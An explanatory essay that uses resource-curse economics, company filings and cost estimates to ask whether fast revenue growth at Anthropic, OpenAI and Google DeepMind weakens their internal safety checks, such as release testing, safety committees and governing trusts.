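# Does sudden commercial success weaken safety institutions inside AI companies?

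## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have internal safety checks. Staff test models for dangerous abilities before release, and some boards and committees can stop a launch. The companies set up many of these checks when they earned far less than they do now. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, a pace that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treated as a slowdown. The question is whether revenue growth this fast strengthens or weakens the checks. Little research tests this directly on AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from oil states and other industries, so applying it to AI companies requires inference.

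There is a good case that money helps safety, since it pays for researchers, testing tools and compute, the chips and data-center capacity on which AI models train and run. Customers may also reward safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which one provider sells access to an AI model to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider recovers part of its safety spending through higher access fees. Competition among the customer firms generally raises the provider's investment further. This result is theoretical and assumes that the customer firms are all alike. The incentive also comes only from harms that impose costs on those firms, so it doesn't extend to a disaster that harms only people who aren't customers.

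The argument that commercial success weakens safety institutions starts from the opportunity cost of delay, which is the sales a company loses by releasing a model later, plus any market position it loses to rivals. If a new model would bring in $1 million a day, sixty more days of testing cost $60 million in sales. If it would bring in $50 million a day, the same sixty days cost $3 billion, even though the testers' salaries are the same. An executive who might put up with a slow safety committee when the delay costs $60 million has a reason to get rid of it when the delay costs $3 billion.

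*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may also keep AI companies from thoroughly studying or publicizing findings that could hurt their products' sales or regulatory treatment. It relies on lawsuits over harms from deployed systems and does not compare richer companies with poorer ones. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Because a prospectus lists possible risks, the passage acknowledges that commercial success and safety could conflict but is not evidence that they have.

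Both accounts can be true of the same company in the same year, since it can triple its safety staff while shortening its tests. Rising income makes it easier to afford staff and computing for safety research, but it also makes measures that take time, such as longer testing or a pause in training, more expensive. By Mowshowitz's reading of its accounts, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so a shortage of cash would be a poor excuse for thin safety work there. Mowshowitz also thought that the company, when addressing investors, was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

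### Two oil producers

Economists and political scientists have studied a similar puzzle in countries. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have worse government or slower growth than similar countries without them, a finding called the resource curse. Researchers dispute whether it holds in general. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but considers the variation around that average more interesting than the average.

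Norway and Nigeria show how different the effects of an oil windfall can be. When companies found oil under the North Sea in the 1960s, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that kept watch on officials. Oil made it one of the richest countries in the world, and it saves much of the income in a state-owned investment fund. Nigeria became independent in 1960, and the army took power within six years. Oil became a major factor in its politics only in the early 1970s, when the price shot up. According to The Conversation's *Why being endowed with oil is not always a boon*, oil caused neither Nigeria's coups nor its civil war, but the windfall made an already fragile state more fragile.

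In both countries the institutions, good or bad, came before the money, and that order matters. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) generalized this in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* and tested it across countries. Extra resources lower national income where institutions are "grabber friendly" and raise it where they are "producer friendly". Institutions are grabber friendly when people do better by capturing existing wealth than by producing more. These results contradicted Sachs and Warner's earlier finding that institutions played no role.

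Norway and Nigeria differ in far more than their institutions, so comparing them illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it. Applied to an AI company, the claim would be that the effect of new money depends on how strong the company's checks were when the money arrived. This is a hypothesis, and it may not hold because companies differ from states. A company's staff can resign, its customers can go elsewhere, and outside courts enforce its contracts.

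### Windfall and rent

A windfall is a large, fast rise in an organization's income or wealth that its existing rules and staff for handling money are not ready for. A company that doubles in size over fifteen years, hiring auditors and updating its rules as it grows, has not had a windfall. A jump in the value of a company's shares can be a windfall even if sales don't grow, because it changes what the founders and employees stand to lose.

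Rent is a narrower idea, meaning income above what the producer needs to keep producing. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump, including a normal return to investors, and sells for $70, $60 of the price is rent. Most revenue from a cheap oil field is rent, and whoever controls the field can spend it on almost anything.

AI revenue is less clearly rent. Mills reported that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Much of the new income may therefore go to suppliers, leaving the company with a windfall but perhaps not much rent. Oil income tempts a ruler to ignore people, whereas a company in this position may be tempted to rush because it feels that it can't wait.

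### Three companies and their legal forms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come up most often in what follows, and they differ in who can overrule whom.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. But on safety and security issues, the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), a signed memorandum of understanding, requires the company's board to consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. However, the two boards share most of their members. Under the terms in Delaware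 News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to get at least two directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with no nonprofit parent. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application to sell shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect and remove a majority of its directors. A single special share will give the seven co-founders, acting through a company of their own, 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

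Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a conventional publicly traded corporation with no trust or foundation overseeing it. A surge in AI income there also goes to a company that was already very rich, which makes it a useful comparison.

### What a safety institution can stop

A safety institution is a rule, body, budget or right inside a company that can delay, change or stop a model's development or release on safety grounds. A statement of values that binds nobody doesn't count, however sincere, because it lacks that power. Seven kinds of safety institution appear repeatedly.

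| Safety institution | What it is | What it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier safety framework | A company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them | Training or release, until the safeguards in the policy are in place |
| Safety team | Staff who look for ways a model could cause harm | A risk going unnoticed; a release only if management gives the team a veto |
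| Board committee | Directors with special responsibility for safety | A release, where its terms include the power to halt one |
| Trust or foundation | A body with power over the company's board | Directors who neglect the mission, by removing them |
| Compute earmark | Computing capacity that the company reserves for safety research | The transfer of that capacity to products |
| Release testing | Trials of a finished model before launch | The launch of a model that fails, if a failing result is binding |
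| Right to speak out | Protection for staff who report a danger | The concealment of a problem from the board, a regulator or the public |

These powers vary widely in strength. One of the strongest on paper belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the committee can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). So a company can still stop a launch during a boom, but one case that the company decided on and announced itself doesn't show how many other models should have been held back.

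The institutions also depend on one another. A committee with full power to halt a release will not use that power if the safety team has lost the people who would have found the problem.

### Erosion and replacement

Erosion is a lasting loss of a safety institution's authority, resources, independence or information, without an equivalent replacement. Whether there is a replacement is the hardest part to judge, because companies often reorganize and a check removed from one part of the company can reappear in another.

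In OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, one safety check seems to have been replaced rather than lost. The nonprofit stopped managing the business directly, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI keep the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit, with powers consistent with earlier practice, including the power to halt a model. The committee's authority therefore seems to have survived in a new legal form, which the two attorneys general can now enforce. Someone who looked only at the end of direct management would conclude that the nonprofit had also lost control over releases. The comparison with the committee's earlier powers is uncertain because they are apparently set out in a document that OpenAI has not published.

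Other parts of the same restructuring look worse. OpenAI had once reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, for the nonprofit to govern. The restructuring dropped that commitment and put nothing in its place except the nonprofit's say over safety decisions and the choice of directors. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, called the overall result a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's former control, though far better than what OpenAI had first proposed. Each check has to be judged separately, because a single verdict on the restructuring would hide these differences.

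The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). That same month, the company merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). To judge whether these changes weakened safety at OpenAI, we need to know more than the organization chart, including whether the people who do the assessments can still delay a launch, how many of them there are, whom they answer to and what they get to see.

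### The intelligence curse is a different claim

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse" also applies the resource curse to AI, but it concerns what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs. They argue that states and companies now invest in people largely because they get work, taxes and votes in return. An oil state can neglect schools because its income comes from oil. If AI systems came to produce most income, every state and large company would face a similar temptation to neglect people. Drago and Laine expect this temptation to be stronger than in oil states because AI keeps improving, while oil runs out.

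That argument concerns states and companies that no longer need workers, not the checks inside an AI company. Either problem could occur without the other. A company could dismantle its release testing while hiring thousands of people, or keep exemplary testing in a world where hardly anyone has a job. The remedies therefore differ. Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful and democratic institutions strong, which would do little about a safety committee whose members would gain from a quick launch.

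### The order of the judgment

A director, trustee, regulator, investor or employee judging a particular company should first measure how much new money came in, how fast, and how much of it is economic rent. If the rise was slow or small, the money is less likely to have weakened the company's safety checks. They should then identify how money could weaken a given check, for example because delay becomes more expensive or because safety staff own valuable stock. Without such a mechanism, a boom and a weaker committee in the same year may be a coincidence.

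An observer should form expectations before examining an AI company's own record. The experience of governments and of firms in other industries gives a rough idea of what usually happens after a windfall, and starting there makes the observer less likely to treat every reorganization as proof that success has weakened safety. The observer should then examine the company's safety institutions one at a time, counting any that replaced those it lost.

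Even if a company's safety institutions did weaken, the cause may have nothing to do with its commercial success. Rivals may have pushed it to move faster, the danger from its models may have grown faster than anyone could test them, or the politics may have changed. A company that drops a rule because a competitor ignored the same rule might have dropped it even if it had not been commercially successful.

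The choice of protection comes last because it depends on the cause. If managers are spending a windfall badly, a spending rule could help by limiting or directing in advance how much money goes to each purpose each year. Such a rule would not address the conflict of interest of directors whose shares gain from every release. In that case, people who do not share in the gains must make the decisions about releases, and they need to learn of problems while they can still act on them.

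## Measuring the windfall

Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The later figure comes from the amended share-sale application of November 2, 2026, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue had already grown twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

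Anthropic's existing customers account for much of the rise. Its net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900%. Such growth can reverse quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

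Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives a run rate of $68 billion, but its recorded revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. The run rate better shows what a day's delay costs now, while the recorded figure is closer to the amount of business the company's staff have had to handle under its rules.

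### Losses and cash

Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, despite a net loss of $80.7 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, noted that $72.4 billion of the loss came from accounting charges that involved no cash. Mowshowitz explained that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, so when the shares rose, the recorded value of the notes rose too. The company's success thus increased its reported loss.

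The third quarter's operating loss of $567 million reflects a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss also reflects $5.0 billion for compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts. That was a real cost, which the company incurred because demand grew faster than it had planned for.

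Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering in November and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to suppliers and partners (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums come to roughly $250 billion, before subtracting fees and spending since September.

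Very little of this money came from sales. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, which was more than it held at the time. Unlike an oil state, which saves money from oil it has already sold, Anthropic got its savings mostly from investors who expect growth in return.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the October filing left the grand total blank. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quoted an investor's figure of $637 billion, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The November 2 amendment gave an official total of $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, including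 those signed after September. A further amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Spending could exceed even the official total. Sean found that the first amendment's table of obligations omitted additional Google computing for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

These totals also include both contracts that Anthropic can exit and contracts that it can't. The terms below come from Sean and, for SpaceX, from Fried.

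| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Way out for Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract; must otherwise pay the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Only for a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
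| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice |

The size of Anthropic's commitments depends heavily on how the SpaceX contract is counted. Kahn put the total for these four suppliers at $389.9 billion. Subtracting the minimums for Google (then $114.5 billion), Amazon and Microsoft leaves exactly $120.5 billion, so his total counts the SpaceX deal at its full value. But Anthropic could end that deal for about $9 billion, based on the top rate of $3.1 billion a month.

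The payment dates matter more than the total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

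### Customers, backers and founders

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Fried reported. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The customers in those marketplaces are other firms, so Anthropic depends less on the three companies as buyers than that share suggests. The three also have influence that the share doesn't reflect, because they supply Anthropic's compute, own its shares and compete with it.

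Some of the financing is tied directly to computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit line from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic's May funding round included $15 billion from large cloud companies and money from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix (Anthropic, 2026). The $26.0 billion private sale in November went to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Their new shares carry no votes, but most of these companies also gain when Anthropic buys more computing.

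Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). At the offering price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which raised the value of each holding to more than $23 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes each founder's wealth by about $240 million.

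This wealth is mostly on paper. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, for about $2 billion, or 2% of the shares on sale. People who have not sold are more exposed to the share price than people who have, so the small sales don't suggest a weak incentive. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive, but they still have an interest in a high share price because it would make their gifts larger.

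### What a 90-day delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic holds back one new model for 90 days of further testing. Sales of existing products keep revenue at the third-quarter level of $17.0 billion for another quarter, when it would otherwise have grown by 45%. The company then forgoes about $7.6 billion in revenue, which is about 6% of its cash at the end of September and about 3% of its cash after the share sales.

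This estimate could be too high, because some growth would come from models already on sale. It could also be too low, because a delay may push back later growth too. If R is quarterly revenue and g is the growth rate per quarter, losing one quarter's growth costs gR. If every later quarter's growth also arrives one quarter late, the loss over a year is R((1 + g)⁴ − 1), which is far larger when growth is fast.

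| Assumption | Revenue forgone | Share of September cash | Share of cash after the share sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of one quarter's growth depends on the model | $3.8 billion | 3% | 2% |
| All of one quarter's growth depends on it | $7.6 billion | 6% | 3% |
| As above, and customers worth a quarter of existing revenue leave for those 90 days | $11.9 billion | 9% | 5% |
| All growth arrives a quarter late, counted over a year, at 20% growth per quarter | $18.2 billion | 14% | 7% |
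| The same, at 45% growth per quarter | $58.0 billion | 44% | 23% |

The last row is an extreme case, since Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate to fall. But any lost revenue would reduce Anthropic's cash by nearly the same amount, because its largest compute contracts charge for a minimum amount of compute whether or not Anthropic uses it.

Anthropic could pay for any of these delays, and could even survive a year without growth. Revenue that year would be about $68 billion, while commitments would be $71 billion and other cash costs about $23 billion at the third-quarter rate. The shortfall of roughly $25 billion is a tenth of its cash after the share sales.

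Anthropic would become unable to pay for its fixed contracts only if growth stopped for much longer than 90 days. If the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027. If revenue and other costs stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would run out of money around the end of 2030. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out new contracts and new fundraising.

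Investors' expectations would take effect much sooner. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A valuation is a judgment about future income, and the company can't spend it. PitchBook (2026) estimated that even the earlier valuation of $965 billion would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify it, at least five times the current annualized level. At $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price removes $15 billion of shareholders' wealth, about twice the revenue lost in the basic case.

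Investors' growth expectations therefore probably limit Anthropic's ability to delay by 90 days more than cash or contracts do. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, since the shares have traded only since November 19 and nobody has measured how they respond to a safety delay. Investors might even welcome a delay that prevented a costly accident. If the inference is right, a reserve to fund delay would help Anthropic less than its size suggested, because the company already has the cash.

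### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's finances are much tighter. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. The annualized figure combines current subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage, so it is less reliable than Anthropic's recorded revenue. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

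If a 90-day delay made OpenAI miss another quarter of 50% growth, it would forgo about $6 billion. This is less than Anthropic's loss in the basic case, but almost a third of what OpenAI was trying to raise. A shortage of cash could therefore limit a delay at OpenAI when it would not at Anthropic. So pressure on OpenAI's safety checks in late 2026 may come more from a shortage of money than from a windfall, even though its revenue had grown quickly until September.

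Insiders blamed the flat revenue largely on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Caution may also have contributed, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the two explanations are hard to separate. A full comparison with Anthropic would also need figures for OpenAI's compute commitments and its employees' share sales. PitchBook noted that OpenAI had filed its draft prospectus confidentially, so outsiders have no public filing like Anthropic's in which to check either.

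Google DeepMind's income is even harder to isolate because Alphabet does not report it separately. Google uses the division's models in search, advertising and cloud services, which earned money before those models existed, so any estimate of the division's income depends on how much of each sale one credits to AI. Google also rents computing to its competitor Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models through its marketplace and owns Anthropic shares, so a jump in Alphabet's AI income could partly reflect the success of Claude. For Google DeepMind, the cost of delaying a particular model may be easier to estimate than the size of any windfall.

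### Is this a windfall at all?

One could object that Anthropic's gains are nothing like oil money. The company earned its revenue by making something customers chose, rivals can take those customers away, and suppliers have a claim on much of the income.

Anthropic's revenue can be a windfall even though the company earned it, because a windfall depends on how quickly the money arrives and how prepared the recipient is. A twelvefold rise in revenue within a year would strain most organizations, and the expensive compute that Anthropic rented at short notice suggests that demand exceeded its plans. Fried reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee, slightly below the figure for the chipmaker Nvidia. This ratio is too high for a company that is hiring quickly, because it divides the latest twelve months of revenue by the last reported annual headcount, but it might still suggest that staff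 numbers have not kept up. None of these figures measures how prepared the safety staff were.

Competition is a better objection, at least to calling the revenue rent. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Computing for research and future models cost another $9.7 billion. If rent means income above the cost of serving today's customers, a large part of the revenue is rent, even after salaries and marketplace fees. If Anthropic must keep building better models to hold those customers, most of the research spending is a cost of staying in business, and little rent remains. Its revenue would then differ from that of an oil field, which keeps producing without a new and better field every few months. OpenAI's two flat months after a disappointing model favor this second view.

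The commitments to suppliers also leave Anthropic less money to waste. But they resemble a government's borrowing against future oil income, because Anthropic has promised payments up to 2045 based on revenue that customers have mostly not committed to provide. In June its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. The supplier commitments therefore make Anthropic less like a ruler with easy money to spend and more like a government that can't afford for its income to stop growing.

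Anthropic's case resembles an oil boom in four ways: the money arrived very quickly, much of it comes from a few large companies, the people who run the company gained enormously, and future spending depends on the boom continuing. Unlike an oil state's income, however, Anthropic's is neither cheap to produce nor secure. "Windfall" is therefore an accurate term, but only part of the revenue counts as "rent".

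## Finding the mechanism by which money could weaken a check

A windfall can weaken a safety institution only if the money changes what people in the company want to do or what they can get away with, so we can't tell from its size alone whether it will. Researchers have proposed several ways this happens in resource-rich countries, and four of them apply to companies well enough to be worth looking for. They are hypotheses even for countries, because Ross's review of the research, *Politics of the resource curse*, found considerable disagreement about which mechanisms cause the harm. The models also explain wasted income, slow growth and unaccountable government rather than the loss of safety checks.

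### The value of staying in charge

A boom makes being in charge more valuable, so the people in charge spend more to stay there. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier's *Political foundations of the resource curse* (2013), which simplifies their 2006 article, models this with a politician who faces one election. The government owns a stock of oil. Before the election, the politician decides how much to pump and how many supporters to hire into government jobs, which pay better than private jobs but produce nothing. Hiring raises the chance of re-election, and a politician who loses gets nothing afterwards.

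The model's key condition is

p₁ + Π(G) p₂R′(e) = 0

Here p₁ and p₂ are the oil prices before and after the election, e is the amount pumped before it, and R(e) is the amount left to pump afterwards. R′(e) is the change in R when the politician pumps one more barrel before the election, so it is negative. Π(G) is the chance of re-election, which rises with G, the number of supporters hired. The politician pumps until the gain from one more barrel before the election equals the resulting loss after it, multiplied by the chance of re-election. Someone acting for the whole country would count that loss in full. Because Π is below 1, the politician counts only part of it and always pumps too much before the election.

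Suppose that oil sells at the same price in both periods, that pumping e million barrels in the first period leaves R(e) = 100 − e²/60 million for the second, and that the politician has a 0.6 chance of staying in office. The country gets the most oil by pumping 30 million barrels first, which leaves 85 million for later, a total of 115 million. The politician pumps 50 million first, which leaves about 58 million, so the country loses almost 7 million barrels.

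If the price doubles in both periods, the best plan doesn't change, but holding office is worth more, so the politician hires more supporters. If this raises the chance of re-election to 0.75, the politician pumps only 40 million barrels in the first period, and the total recovers to about 113 million. A lasting boom thus makes the politician more careful with the oil but also leads to more waste elsewhere. When everyone expects the boom to end, the politician instead pumps more while the price is high, has less to gain from a second term, hires fewer supporters and cares even less about the future.

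Whether the country ends up richer depends on how easily politicians can win votes by offering jobs. In a 2005 draft of the original article, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier conclude that a rule forcing the government to hire on merit could remove the curse, even if nothing else changed. They also derive the same results for a dictator, who needs the support of a smaller group. In 2013 Robinson and colleagues acknowledged that they had misspecified the politician's utility in the original article, and that its explanation of why supporters can trust the offer of a job would have to change. The results still hold in the simpler version, which takes the effect of jobs on votes as given.

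In a company, the incumbent is a chief executive or a group of founders, who can reward allies with stock, promotions, budgets or board seats. Suppose further testing costs $100 million now and would prevent a $150 million loss in three years. An executive who cares only about losses that occur while they hold the job, and has a 60% chance of still holding it then, values the testing at $90 million and skips it. If that chance were 75%, the executive would value the testing at $112.5 million and approve it.

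This complicates a common worry about founders who use a boom to secure their control. They weaken the people who could overrule them, but they also give themselves more reason to avoid a disaster later. On this model, the leader most likely to cut testing is one who expects the boom, or their own tenure, to be short. *The Political Economy of Public Income Volatility* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2015) finds that uncertainty about future income improves policy by making power less valuable, but worsens it by lowering the incumbent's chance of keeping power. Anthropic's revenue is uncertain in this way because many of its customers can leave at short notice.

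### Several strong groups and one pool

A windfall can also do harm when nobody is firmly in charge. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) models a country with weak legal and political institutions, where several powerful groups, such as provinces, unions and industrial conglomerates, draw on the same national wealth through the government's budget. In the model, a windfall leads the groups to increase their total claims by more than the windfall itself, and growth falls.

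The shared pool earns a return of α. Each group can also move wealth into a private store, such as a secret foreign bank account, which earns a lower return, β, but which the other groups can't reach. A group will leave wealth in the pool only if the pool still earns it at least β after the others have taken their part. With two groups, as Lane and Tornell's 1997 draft, *Voracity and Growth*, sets out, each therefore takes a fraction α − β of the pool every year. With n groups each takes (α − β)/(n − 1), and the pool grows at the rate

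α − n(α − β)/(n − 1) = (nβ − α)/(n − 1)

The return on the pool, α, has a minus sign in the final expression, so a windfall, which the model represents as a rise in α, slows growth. The table shows the effect of raising α from 10% to 13% while β stays at 8%.

| | Total claims before | Total claims after | Growth before | Growth after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups | 4% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
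| Four groups | 2.7% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A windfall of 3 percentage points raises total claims by 6 points when there are two groups and by 4 points when there are four. No group is making a mistake, because the others would take whatever part of the windfall it left in the pool.

Lane and Tornell concluded that spreading power over more groups leads to faster growth and a smaller overreaction to windfalls. More groups means more claimants, but each must demand less if the others are to keep anything in the pool, and the second effect is stronger in the model. A single group does better still, because it has no other group to take from and saves or invests the windfall. Tornell and Lane's *Are Windfalls a Curse?* (1994) includes Indonesia under Suharto and Chile under Pinochet among its examples of such unified control. Concentrating power is therefore the surest way to prevent voracity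 in this model, but it would be a poor recommendation for a company whose safety checks exist to restrain its leaders.

The result on dilution depends on the groups being equally strong. Claeys and Maravalle, in *Policy Rent Seeking, Growth and Inequality in a Model with Voracity*, let bargaining power differ and found that an additional group could either help or hurt growth. Strulik (2012), in *The voracity effect revisited*, found that if people are fairly reluctant to shift their consumption between years, there is another equilibrium in which no group uses the private store, all the groups are better off, and voracity disappears. In *Voracity and Growth Reconsidered*, Strulik also found that a windfall makes groups voracious when they are poor and divided, but speeds up growth when their incomes are high.

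Teams at an AI company often compete for compute rather than money, so voracity is possible even at a company with well over $100 billion in cash, where Strulik's second result would seem to make it unlikely. A company can have plenty of cash but too few chips, as Anthropic did when it rented capacity at short notice and high prices. Product teams want chips to serve customers, research teams want them to train the next model, and infrastructure teams decide what runs where. If nobody enforces a division, each team has a reason to reserve more than it needs, since any capacity it gives up goes to another team. Idle chips under one team's control are the equivalent of the private store. Safety research is vulnerable in this competition because it brings in no revenue that its staff could cite to justify their share.

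The closest test inside a company is *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010), which used the internal accounts of a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and twenty business units, covering 2002 to 2006. In that time, headquarters received eight large sums of cash from selling stakes in other companies, most of them in unrelated lines of business. Investment across the units rose by about 40% on average in the quarters when the cash arrived. Managers with more power or better connections increased investment about 40% more than their peers did, and differences in ability or in the units' prospects didn't explain the gap. An earlier version, *Looking Inside a Conglomerate* (2008), suggested that bargaining power mattered only when managers divided unexpected cash ad hoc, not in formal budgeting. The published article, *Opening the black box*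 (2013), reported that the powerful managers overinvested and that their units then performed worse.

This is good evidence that a windfall goes to well-connected managers when no rule divides it in advance, though it comes from one company. It is not evidence of voracity in Lane and Tornell's sense, because total claims on the cash rose by far less than the windfall. The average windfall was about two and a half times the conglomerate's yearly capital spending, so a 40% rise in one quarter's investment used only about 4% of it. The company's chief executive and its approval process for large investments may have limited the claims.

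### A ruler who no longer needs taxpayers

English kings who wanted to fight wars had to negotiate with lords and commoners for taxes, and annual parliaments grew out of the bargaining. Silver and gold from the Americas freed the Spanish crown from its parliament. Robinson and colleagues treat this account, by the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, as a forerunner of the idea of the rentier state.

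Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the modern meaning of "rentier state" to Hussein Mahdavy, who in 1970 described states that receive substantial rents from foreigners. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rent directly to the state and only a few people help generate it, while the majority merely distribute or use it. Ross then separates three ways such income could protect a government. First, people who pay little or no tax are less likely to demand a say in how the government spends its money. Second, the government can spend money on patronage to soften existing demands for democracy. Third, it can use its money to keep independent social groups from forming (the group formation effect).

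The taxation argument has a weak point. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but these had not turned into pressure for democracy. Ross also tested the rentier effect alongside two other explanations. His later *Oil and Democracy Revisited* (2009) reported little support for two of the three, even though oil did seem to keep authoritarian governments in place.

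In a company, the equivalent of a taxpayer is anyone whose contribution the leaders need and who can ask for something in return. A young AI company may need donors who care about its mission and researchers who would work elsewhere if it neglected safety. They can obtain a charter, a board seat or a reserved share of compute. Once customers and investors supply billions of dollars, the leaders can do without the donors and hire other researchers. If this is the mechanism, promises should lapse soon after the company stops needing the people who obtained them.

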